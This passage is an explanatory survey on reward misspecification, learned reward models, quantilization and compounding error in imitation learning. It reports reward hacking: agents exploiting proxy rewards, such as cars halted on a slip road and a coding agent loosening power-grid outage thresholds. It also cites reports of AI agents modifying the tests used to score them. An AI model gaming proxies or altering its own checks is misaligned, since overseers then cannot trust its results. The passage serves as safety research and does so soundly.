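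Since $u$ can be any number, the eventual loss has no limit if two assumptions hold. First, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. This isn't true in the table, where the loss stops growing once diversity and well-being reach 0. Second, the set of states in the first step must be closed and bounded, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second assumption holds, for example, if each further unit of an attribute adds less and less value for the resources it uses and some technical conditions are met.

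A safety constraint can set a minimum for an omitted attribute. If the designers require diversity to stay at 5 or above, the final value in the example rises from 14.1 to 17.2, but well-being still falls to 0 because the constraint protects only diversity.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, one of which is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then also a gain in true value. They acknowledge that this is difficult because the list of omitted attributes is presumably long and unknown.

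The other is for people to update the proxy regularly, each time choosing the attributes that currently give the most value per unit of resources. At the start of the example, those are revenue and quality. Once all four attributes reach 5, they are equally valuable, so a person who checked then would know to stop. Regular updates guarantee an improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. If a robot could destroy a lot of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. People also have to be able to observe the omitted attributes, which may be hard for something like community well-being.

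### Experiments with more capable agents

The theorem doesn't show how often a real training process gets far enough to do damage. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards and trained agents of different capability on each. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a different measure, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. To vary capability, the researchers mainly changed the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment, but also the length of training, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations.

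Five of the nine proxies led to policies with a low true reward. In four of those five cases, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour beyond a certain network size, and the true reward dropped sharply.

In one example, networks of different sizes controlled cars merging onto a motorway. The true goal was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let the controlled cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the controlled cars on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway then drove faster, which raised the average speed, but the people stuck on the slip road had a much longer commute.

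The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, even for the trained agents. An engineer who checked for this correlation could therefore have approved a proxy that later failed.

Four of the nine proxies did no such harm. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the score. Proxy and goal had different definitions, but the best way to achieve one also served the other. (Some agents did exploit a bug that left the plane motionless at the start of the level.)

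These results are good evidence that greater capability can turn a harmless error in a reward into a harmful one, but weak evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers chose the errors. The "true" reward was also sometimes debatable. In the insulin environment, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. The larger network's treatment lowered the risk but cost more, and many patients would prefer it.

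Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. One detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89% of the time in one traffic task but only 45% of the time in the COVID task. Random guessing would give 50%. Another detector scored 88% in the COVID task but only 57% in a different traffic task. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

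More recently, theorists have studied how much designers must specify to make strong optimisation safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a coding agent that runs software for a power grid and must reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. The designers could forbid this, but for a sufficiently capable agent they would need to describe a safe outcome for nearly every situation. The paper estimates that describing one outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that the agent would need millions or billions of outcomes because most would turn out to be unattainable. This estimate rests on strong assumptions. In the main theorem, knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extension allows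 perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. People, however, can infer a lot about other kinds of disaster from learning that one blackout is bad.

The same paper cites recent reports of AI agents exceeding what their task called for by modifying the tests used to score them.

### A score learned from data

Engineers can train a network to predict the reward, for example from people's ratings of recorded behaviour, instead of writing a formula by hand. Chatbot developers do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A learned *reward model* can cover far more situations than a formula, but it is reliable only where it had enough training data.

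Suppose one in 10,000 of the rated examples shows the delivery robot crossing a loading bay full of reversing lorries. The raters scored these examples 0, but the reward model gives them 1, the highest possible score, and scores everything else perfectly. Its average error on the training data is 0.0001, which looks excellent. A policy trained to maximise this score will learn to cross the loading bay whenever it can, so it will spend its time in the one place where the reward model is wrong.

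*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), by Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, uses the term *error-regret mismatch* for cases where a reward model has a low average error on its training data but the policy that maximises it has high regret. *Regret* measures how far a policy falls short of the best one, on a scale from 0 (the best possible) to 1 (the worst). The optimisation itself causes a distribution shift, because it moves the policy away from the data on which the reward model looked accurate.

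Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough error does rule out high regret, provided the data include every possible combination of state and action. To keep regret below $L$, it is sufficient that the average error $\epsilon$, as a fraction of the range of rewards, satisfies

$$\epsilon\ <\ \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of total reward}}{\text{range of reward per step}}\cdot D_{\min}\cdot L$$

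$D_{\min}$ is the share of the data that covers the rarest combination of state and action. In the most favourable case, the first two factors multiply to $1/\sqrt2$. If the rarest combination appears in one in a million training examples and the designers will accept a regret of 0.1, the average error then has to be below about 0.00000007. There is also a proof that no formula of this kind could allow an average error more than $\sqrt2$ times as large.

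If the error stays at a fixed, realistic level $\epsilon$, a mismatch is possible whenever some bad policy visits only situations that together make up less than $\epsilon$ of the data. A reward model can overrate all of those situations and still have an average error below $\epsilon$. More data may not help if many bad policies visit completely separate situations. With 101 such policies and an error of 1%, at least one policy's situations must make up less than 1% of the data. For a chatbot, the separate situations could be different styles of harmful answer, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space, which the training data would hardly ever contain.

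These worst-case results show that a reward model with low error can still be dangerous, but not that training will produce such a model. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they call their results weak evidence that current methods aren't mature enough for high-stakes use. A related problem is that policies trained only on recorded data can overestimate the value of actions missing from that data.

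### Searching less hard

If strong optimisation causes the trouble, designers can weaken it. RLHF usually does this by penalising the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, such as the model before this stage of training. When the penalty has weight $\tau$, the best policy chooses plan $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\tau}$$

Here $\hat r(a)$ is the plan's proxy score. Suppose the reference policy picks a harmful plan one time in 10,000, and that plan scores 1 point more than the others, which all score the same. With a penalty weight of $\tau=1$, the chance of harm rises only to about 2.7 in 10,000, but with $\tau=0.1$ it rises to 69%. A larger penalty weight is safer, but it limits the shift towards good plans just as much.

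How well the penalty works also depends on the size of the errors in the score. If a reward model overrates the harmful plan by 10 points instead of 1, the chance of choosing it is 69% even with $\tau=1$. Such a large error can go unnoticed because the plan is so rare in the data. Fluri and colleagues prove that this kind of penalty gives no worst-case guarantee if the reference policy makes some bad actions sufficiently unlikely.

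*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* has a more hopeful theorem about the same penalty. Even when designers can convey very little about what they want, some combination of proxy and penalty weight usually makes the agent more useful than one that acts without any information. But the theorem doesn't specify which weight to use. If the weight is too high, the agent achieves little, and if it's too low, the original danger returns.

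*Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the search in a different way. It starts with a base distribution of plans that the designers trust, such as the plans of human drivers. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a quantilizer as a machine that ranks outcomes by score and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this with picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe even though nobody has inspected each apple.

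Restricting the choice to a fraction $q$ makes any plan at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. This limits harm, but also the chance of finding a rare, very good plan. In the table below, one plan in 10,000 is harmful, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The last column is for a task that only one plan in a million can solve.

| Fraction $q$ | Chance of harm, at most | Average score | Chance of solving the rare task, at most |
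|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no selection) | 0.01% | 5 | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 0.001% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.95 | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 9.9995 | 1% |

For everyday deliveries, choosing from the top 10% works well, because the average score rises from 5 to 9.5 and the risk stays at or below one in 1,000. Choosing from a smaller fraction raises the score only slightly while greatly increasing the possible harm. For the rare task, quantilization is nearly useless at any setting that keeps the risk low. It is therefore much better suited to a robot that should slightly improve on what people already do than to a machine that has to invent something new.

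The designers have to choose $q$ and the base distribution. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applied quantilization to agents with unreliable rewards, left open how an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Recorded human driving is a natural base distribution for the delivery robot, but the robot has to choose a whole delivery at once. If it picked from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps, it could make a particular sequence up to 10 billion times as likely as it was for the human drivers, and the limit on harm would be worthless.

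## How small imitation errors lead out of the safe data

Designers can train a robot to copy people instead of maximising a score, so that training doesn't become a search for gaps in their rules. *Imitation learning* means training a policy on demonstrations. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, a network learns to predict the action a human took in a given situation. Nobody has to write a reward, and if the humans drove safely, every training example shows safe driving.

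The policy can still drift into danger. Suppose the delivery robot's human drivers always kept to the middle of the pavement. The trained policy steers slightly too far left, which puts the robot 5 cm off centre. The view from there differs a little from anything in the logs, so the next prediction is a little worse, and soon the robot is 12 cm off centre. By the time it reaches the kerb, the network is choosing actions for a view that appears nowhere in its training data. This build-up of small errors is called *compounding error*. The policy's own actions cause the distribution shift, so it can happen even when the street and the weather are exactly as they were in training.

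A policy's mistake changes the situation it must act in next. A network that sorts photographs doesn't have this problem, because mislabeling one photograph doesn't make the next one harder.

Engineers met this problem early with ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a converted Chevrolet van using a video camera and a laser rangefinder. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reports that ALVINN learned to drive in under five minutes from a human driver's responses. Dean Pomerleau saw that a good driver who stays in the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there, so he added camera images shifted and rotated to look as if the van had gone off course, together with the steering that would correct it.

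### From one mistake to a ruined run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad compounding error can get. Suppose a run lasts $T$ steps and each step has a penalty between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the policy and the expert would choose different actions at step $t$, in the situations the *expert* gets into. The average of these chances over the run is $\epsilon$, which is roughly what an engineer measures by testing the policy on recorded demonstrations.

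The derivation has three steps:

1. Until the policy makes its first mistake, it does what the expert would have done and has the same costs.
2. The chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$.
3. After that mistake, the worst case is that every remaining step costs 1 more than it would have cost the expert. There are $T-t+1$ such steps, including step $t$ itself, and that is never more than $T$.

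If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, then

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\ =\ T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps that can go wrong as a result.

Suppose the delivery robot's policy has an error rate of 0.001 per step, with errors independent of each other. If it recovers from each mistake at once, it spends 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps off course in an average run of 100 steps. If it never recovers, it spends about 5. The difference widens quickly for longer runs:

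| Steps in the run | Average steps off course, immediate recovery | Average steps off course, no recovery | The bound $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

The bound is about twice the true figure for short runs because the last step of its derivation treats every mistake as if it happened at the start. At ten decisions per second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes, so a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time could spend over a third of a two-minute trip off course.

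Most real mistakes fall between the two extremes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes them with a number $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost of a run is at most $uT\epsilon$. If an expert could always undo a mistake within five steps, the robot's 100-step run would have an extra cost of at most 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5.

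But in this second bound, $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the *policy* gets into, including those it reaches by mistake. Testing on the expert's recordings doesn't measure that rate, and behaviour cloning provides no training data to keep it low.

### DAgger and the expert on call

Ross and Bagnell had already tried training a separate policy for each time step, with each one practising on the situations that its predecessors led to. That isn't practical for a run of thousands of steps. Ross and colleagues proposed a simpler method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains one policy in repeated rounds:

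1. The expert performs the task, and the engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. They let that policy perform the task and record every situation it gets into.
3. The expert states what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
4. The engineers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and keep the policy that does best in a final check.

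If the delivery robot drifts 30 cm to the left in the second round, the remote driver labels that view with the correct action, which is to steer right. The third policy then has data for a place where the driver would never have gone. The engineers can also let the expert control a random share of the steps in the early rounds, so that a clumsy first policy doesn't fill the data with situations that later policies will never reach. In the experiments, however, letting the policy control every step after the first round often worked best.

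With roughly $uT$ rounds and plenty of data in each, at least one of the policies has a cost that exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the data collected over the $N$ rounds. If the network is too simple to copy the expert both in the middle of the pavement and at the kerb, $\epsilon_N$ will be large and extra rounds won't help. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in both games.

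A crash in a racing game harms nobody, but on a pavement, step 2 means letting a half-trained policy drive among people. Step 3 needs an expert who can give the right answer for situations that are already dangerous, and who may have to judge from a recording how sharply to turn, without feeling how the robot responds. Training is safer if the expert takes over whenever the robot gets too close to someone, but the data then contain fewer of the situations that the policy most needs to learn about. A simulator removes the danger and can use a program as the expert, as in Super Mario Bros., but the policy's mistakes in simulation may differ from its real ones.

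The expert cannot demonstrate how to recover from some mistakes. If the robot has knocked someone over, no later action undoes the harm. In such cases $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the quadratic bound for behaviour cloning. DAgger is most useful for drift, which an expert can correct if asked early enough.

### Counting ruined runs instead of wrong steps

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argued that the gap between copying recordings and copying an expert who can answer questions is smaller than researchers had thought, and that under some conditions the length of the run doesn't matter. The quadratic bound had seemed to show that copying recordings is fundamentally worse.

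Their argument depends on how mistakes are distributed. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps means an average of 0.1 mistakes per run. If the mistakes are independent, about 9.5% of runs contain at least one, and the average time off course is the 4.9 steps shown in the table. If instead all the mistakes happen in one run out of every 1,000, on a route where the policy gets every step wrong, the error rate is still 0.001, but the average time off course is only 0.1 steps, even if the policy never recovers. The quadratic bound doesn't distinguish between these cases because it uses only the error rate per step.

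Foster and colleagues therefore count the share of runs in which the policy ever disagrees with the expert. A run without any disagreement gets the same reward the expert would have gotten, and any other run loses at most $R$, the highest total reward a run can have. The share is the same whether the expert or the policy chooses the actions, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. This removes the step in which errors on the expert's path turn into larger errors on the policy's own path.

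To keep the share low, they train with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises the policy by $-\log p$ if it gave probability $p$ to the expert's action. Adding these penalties over a run gives $-\log$ of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so the training favours policies that get entire runs right. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

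$$\text{lost reward}\ \le\ 8R\cdot\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the training can choose from. Suppose there are 12 million candidate policies, $R$ is 1 and the engineers want 95% confidence. The logarithm is then about 20, so 1,600 demonstrations limit the loss to 0.1. The limit is the same for runs of 100 steps and runs of 10,000.

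That result depends on several conditions. One of the candidates must match the expert exactly. The policy must use the same network at every time step, because a separate network for each step would make $\ln|\Pi|$ grow with $T$. The total reward must also stay bounded. If every step can earn up to 1 point, then $R = T$ and the possible loss grows in proportion to the length of the run, though not its square. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the loss shrinks more slowly as engineers add demonstrations.

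Foster and colleagues also prove that being able to consult an expert during training doesn't improve the worst case when the same network chooses the action at every step. In some problems with only two states and two actions, DAgger, or any other method that consults the expert, needs about as many runs as behaviour cloning. They still expect that behaviour cloning is often unstable in practice and that asking an expert often helps, for reasons that the usual theory is too coarse to capture. One such reason could be that the network cannot represent the expert exactly.

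### When no action ever matches exactly

A policy can press exactly the same button on a game controller as the expert, but it can almost never match the expert's steering angle exactly, because the angle can take any value in a range. If the expert turns the wheel by 4.00 degrees and the policy turns it by 4.01, that counts as a disagreement, and there will be one at almost every step of every run. The share of runs without any disagreement is then zero, even for a policy whose driving any passenger would find faultless.

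*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) starts from this problem. It gives a simple case in which $n$ examples are enough to bring a policy's average error down to about $1/n$, while the chance of an exact match stays at zero. Rounding every angle to the nearest degree would make exact matches possible again, but rounding introduces small errors of its own. Safety therefore depends on whether small errors shrink or grow.

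One of their examples uses a single number $x_t$, the distance off course at step $t$:

$$x_{t+1}=\xi\rho\,x_t+u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the policy's correction, $\rho$ is a known number above 1, and $\xi$ is either +1 or −1. An uncorrected deviation grows at each step, staying on the same side if $\xi=+1$ and switching sides if $\xi=-1$. The demonstrations can't show which value $\xi$ has because the expert was never off course, so $x_t$ was always 0.

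Suppose $\rho$ is 1.1 and the robot starts 1 mm off course. Any smooth policy responds to a small deviation roughly in proportion, with $u_t=kx_t$ for some number $k$.

- With $k=-1.1$, the robot is back on course after one step if $\xi=+1$. If $\xi=-1$, each step multiplies the deviation by 2.2 in size, and after ten steps the robot is 2.7 m off course.
- With $k=0$, the deviation grows by 10% per step in both cases. It takes 100 steps to reach 13.8 m.

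No value of $k$ keeps the growth below 10% per step in both cases. The policy could copy the expert perfectly on every recorded step and still have this problem.

The system in the example is unstable, so a deviation grows if nobody corrects it. Simchowitz and colleagues' main theorem is more surprising because it covers stable systems, in which a small push dies away whether the system is left alone or controlled by the expert. They construct pairs of systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need different corrections off the expert's path, so a correction that steadies one destabilises the other. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both, but it wouldn't be copying the expert. For the worst of these problems, a smooth policy's error in use over $T$ steps is at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the error a good learner can reach on the expert's data, up to a ceiling.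 That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

If the system itself may be unstable and has enough dimensions, they prove that the imitation error grows by a factor of $2^T$ over $T$ steps for every method that learns from recordings alone. The factor passes 1,000 after ten steps.

The two papers reach such different conclusions because they start from different assumptions:

| | Foster and colleagues | Simchowitz and colleagues |
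|---|---|---|
| Can the policy match the expert's action exactly? | Yes, often enough to get whole runs right | No, it is almost always slightly off |
| How do they measure error in training? | By whether any action in a run differs | By how far the actions differ |
| What can one small difference do? | Cost at most the reward for that run | Grow at every step that follows |
| What must the policy learn? | Which of a limited set of candidates is the expert | A smooth curve that no finite set of examples determines exactly |

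Both sets of theorems can therefore be true. A robot arm's joint angles and a vehicle's steering are continuous, so the second column fits most robots better. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove only that hard problems exist, which doesn't show that most robots face one. Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot with continuous actions and an Atari game with discrete ones. In both, the policy's shortfall stayed about the same or fell slightly as the runs got longer.

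A robot's behavior under the learned policy's control matters most. Simchowitz and colleagues show that errors don't compound if small deviations shrink at a steady rate under that control. For example, if deviations shrink by 10% per step and the policy's output never changes faster than its input, the error in use is at most 30 times the error in training, however long the run. Engineers can't tell from demonstrations alone whether deviations will shrink, but they can push a robot slightly off course in a test and measure whether it returns.

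### Teaching a policy to come back

Pomerleau used shifted images to teach ALVINN to correct errors that its human driver hadn't made. Researchers at Google and Waymo used the same idea on a much larger scale in *ChauffeurNet*, an early attempt to drive a real car by imitation.

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of continuous human driving. The network took in a simplified overhead map showing the road, the traffic lights and a box for each vehicle or pedestrian, and it output the car's path for the next two seconds. Pure imitation was enough to handle stop signs, red lights and lane keeping. But when another vehicle was stopped at the side of a narrow street, the simulated car would get stuck behind it or hit it.

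One cause was that the network's input included the car's own recent movements. A human driver who is about to stop at a sign is usually already slowing down, so the network could learn to use the slowing as its cue to stop, rather than the sign. In use, the network itself produces those movements, so if it never begins to slow down, it never stops. Bansal and colleagues hid the recent movements in half of the training examples, which forced the network to use the sign.

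To teach the driving model to recover, Bansal and colleagues altered the recorded paths. They kept the start and end of a path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth curve through the result. The altered path takes the car off course in the middle and returns it to its lane by the end. Some altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road. The researchers kept these and added penalties for any predicted path that overlapped with an obstacle or left the road. In a random half of the examples, they switched off the part of the training that rewarded copying, so that the penalties had more influence.

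Each version drove through 20 simulated scenes of each type. In one type, the car started off-centre and at an angle as it approached a bend. The version trained without altered paths recovered in none of these scenes, the version with only altered paths added recovered in half, and the full method recovered in all 20. In the scenes with a parked car, the full method collided 10% of the time and every other version collided about half the time. Some of the full method's collisions may have been unavoidable because the car approached too fast. The altered paths taught the network to return to its lane, but it also needed the penalties to learn to avoid obstacles.

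The full method was not better at everything. Behind a slow car, it sometimes tried to overtake too aggressively and clipped the edge of the road. On ordinary recorded driving, it predicted the human's path less accurately than pure imitation did, although it drove far better. An engineer who compared the two versions only on recordings would therefore have chosen the worse driver. The finished network drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it wasn't yet fully competitive with conventional planning software, and driving systems have changed a great deal since then.

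The data was easy to alter because the input was a drawing, in which a program can move the car. Camera images are harder to alter convincingly. Engineers can instead disturb the demonstrations while recording them, for example by adding small random movements to the steering so that the human has to keep correcting. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this kind of data can prevent the error from growing exponentially. If the recorded states are spread widely enough around the expert's path, and the expert steadies the system, the error of plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to the length of the run, even if the system would be unstable without the expert. In the one-number example, a single recorded correction from 1 mm off course would reveal whether $\xi$ is +1 or −1.

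The disturbances added during recording have to be large enough to cover the policy's later mistakes, but small enough to be safe. A driver can safely record many corrections with the delivery robot 20 cm off course, but nobody would deliberately steer it to within 10 cm of a pedestrian to record the recovery, so safe data still lack the most dangerous states.

### Predicting several actions at once

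Many current robot policies predict a short sequence of actions, called a *chunk*, and carry out all of it before they use new observations. Engineers often justify this by pointing out that people do the same task in different ways, but Simchowitz and colleagues found that it can help even when the expert always does the same thing. In the stable but difficult systems they studied, deviations grow because the policy keeps reacting to them in the wrong way. During a chunk the policy doesn't react to them, so the system's natural stability has time to damp them.

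They tested this on a simulated version of their hardest stable system. Ordinary behaviour cloning did badly. Throughout training, its errors on held-out demonstrations fell, but its errors when controlling the system rose. Random actions produced larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system damped those errors. A *diffusion policy*, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action, did better than ordinary behaviour cloning. Diffusion policies that predicted chunks of four or eight actions did better still, and their errors did not grow exponentially.

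A policy can also break the pattern by varying its corrections. In the one-number example, it could alternate between $u_t=-1.1x_t$ and $u_t=+1.1x_t$, one of which always cancels the deviation exactly. In the worse case, a 1 mm deviation grows to 2.2 mm after the first step and falls to 0 after the second. The policy doesn't need to know $\xi$, but this depends on the system having one dimension, and no such method works in general for unstable systems with many dimensions.

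Chunks also have drawbacks. A delivery robot that takes ten actions per second and commits to eight at a time can't respond to a child who runs in front of it until the 0.8-second chunk ends. If the robot falls over without correction, such as one that balances on two wheels, a long chunk also gives errors time to grow instead of shrink.

### Training data inside the limits, actions outside them

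Modern robot policies start with far more general knowledge than ALVINN or *ChauffeurNet* had. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Engineers train it on a large, varied dataset, then *fine-tune* it by training it further on demonstrations of a particular task. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a model stays within its limits when all the demonstrations stay within them.

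They used a simulated robot with two arms and four tasks: lifting a pot, placing a shoe, hanging up a mug and placing an empty cup. For each task, they limited each of the 12 arm joints to the range of positions it took in the training data, tightening any limits that went beyond the manufacturer's recommendations. They then fine-tuned two models, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, and tested them in the same kind of conditions as in training. A step counted as safe only if all 12 joints were within their limits.

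On average over the four tasks, π0.5 kept within the position limits on 51.42% of steps and Fast-WAM on 22.99%. The worst result was Fast-WAM's 5.86% when placing the shoe. When Ma and colleagues also limited how far each joint could move in one step, the averages fell to 48.09% and 20.01%.

The limits were the minimum and maximum of the training data, so a joint violated them if it went even a thousandth of a degree further than in any demonstration. These violations are not injuries or near misses. Many of the limits were zero to three decimal places, apparently because a joint rested at zero and moved in only one direction, so a tiny error in the other direction counted as a violation. Scores are also lower because all 12 joints must comply at once. If each joint complied independently on 94.6% of steps, all 12 would comply on only about 51%. The same unconstrained models completed 75%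 and 83% of their tasks.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the problem was compounding error. Since the conditions were familiar, some of the violations probably came from ordinary fitting error, which is present from the first step. Both models also generate each chunk of actions from random noise in a limited number of stages, so their output varies a little even in situations from the training data. Ma and colleagues list fitting error, sampling error and distribution shift as causes but don't measure them separately. The result does show that nothing keeps a network within the range of its training data unless engineers build in a limit.

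ActSafeGuard builds it in. The model starts from noise that lies within the limits and moves towards an action in small stages. If a stage would cross a limit, the method shortens it to end exactly there. For a joint at 0.8 with a limit of 1.0, a proposed move of 0.4 becomes a move of 0.2. Since the starting point is within the limits and no stage leaves them, the final action is too. In general, if $x$ is the current point, $d$ the proposed move and $a_i^\top x\le b_i$ the $i$th limit, the method multiplies $d$ by

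$$s=\min\Big(1,\ \min_{i:\,a_i^\top d>0}\frac{b_i-a_i^\top x}{a_i^\top d}\Big)$$

Every step then complied. But so did every step with the simplest alternative, which lets the model produce any action and then clips it to the nearest permitted value. The methods differ in how well the robot still does its job:

| Position limits | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with no enforcement | 75.25% | 83.25% |
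| Tasks completed with clipping afterwards | 77.25% | 79.50% |
| Tasks completed with ActSafeGuard | 80.25% | 82.00% |

ActSafeGuard applies the same shortening during fine-tuning, so the model can learn to move along a limit instead of pushing against it. When Ma and colleagues kept the shortening but prevented the model from learning how its output affected the shortening, success at placing the shoe under both kinds of limit fell from 98% to 3%. For the cup, under position limits only, success fell from 97% to 95%. Overall, ActSafeGuard outperformed clipping by a few percentage points. The real-robot tests had only five trials for each of the two tasks, too few to show a difference in success.

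Perfect compliance with the joint limits follows from the geometry of the method, so it would hold in unfamiliar conditions too, as long as the limits are right and the motors carry out the commands accurately. But the robot can still leave its safe data. The limits form a 12-dimensional box, and the demonstrations probably fill a small part of it, since a person hanging up a mug moves the joints together in particular ways. Even with every joint inside its own range, the arms can reach a combined position that no demonstration contains, such as one in which they collide.

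## What safe data cannot teach about danger

The demonstrations for the two-armed robot stayed within its limits, so a policy trained only on them can't learn whether a position is missing because it was dangerous or because the task never called for it. As a policy's errors compound, it reaches situations outside its safe data, and those data contain little information about which of these situations are harmful.

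### Many constraints fit the same logs

Suppose a company wants to work out the delivery robot's safety constraint from its logs instead of writing it by hand. Human drivers have steered the robot for a month without doing anything unsafe. The table covers five places, with a cost of 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe.

| Place | In the logs? | Cost function A | Cost function B | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
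| Middle of the pavement | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zebra crossing | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheelchair ramp | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty courtyard | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Loading bay with reversing lorries | No | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Cost function A allows everything, and cost function B allows only what the drivers demonstrated. Both match the logs perfectly, although A would send the robot among the lorries and B would keep it away from every door with a ramp. Six other cost functions match equally well, because each of the three unrecorded places could be safe or unsafe. With 20 unrecorded places, over a million cost functions would match. Another month of driving on the same pavements wouldn't rule out any of them.

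The company can narrow the choice if it knows what the drivers were trying to achieve. If cutting through the loading bay would save two minutes per delivery and no driver ever did it, they probably had a reason. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It needs demonstrations, the reward for the task and a set of candidate constraints:

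1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current guess at the constraint.
2. Find the candidate constraint that gives the policies trained so far the highest cost compared with the expert.
3. Make that constraint the new guess, and repeat.

The algorithm ends up forbidding high-reward behaviour that the expert did not choose. If the true constraint is among the candidates, then after enough rounds the algorithm produces a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint barely more than the expert does.

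That guarantee covers only the demonstrated task. The learned constraint can still be far too strict for other tasks. This happens because a policy that varies its actions during training will visit places all over the map, and the easiest way to separate it from the expert is to forbid every place the expert didn't visit, which gives function B again.

Kim and colleagues therefore use demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint. If a driver uses the wheelchair ramp on one delivery, the ramp must be acceptable for every other delivery too. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with expert routes for ten tasks. The robot could walk through the walls, and each step it took inside one counted as a violation, but the learner never saw the maze or which steps were violations. When it learned from one task's routes, it inferred false walls that would have blocked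 more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the walls.

Identifying a constraint exactly takes far more data, generally as many different expert policies as there are combinations of state and action. A simplified city with 1,000 locations and 5 actions would need 5,000 policies. Each expert must also have given up some reward because of the constraint, so a driver who would never have gone near the loading bay anyway provides no evidence about a constraint there.

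Kim and colleagues argue that a robot doesn't need exact identification. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, enough demonstrated tasks make the policy nearly as safe as the expert on average. The number of tasks required grows with the square of the run length. The guarantee wouldn't cover a company that switched from parcels to hospital supplies, and an average over tasks can hide one dangerous task.

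### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

A more cautious approach is to treat unfamiliar states as probably unsafe, without ruling them out completely. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) does this with a method called SafeQIL, which works on *action values*. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total of future rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

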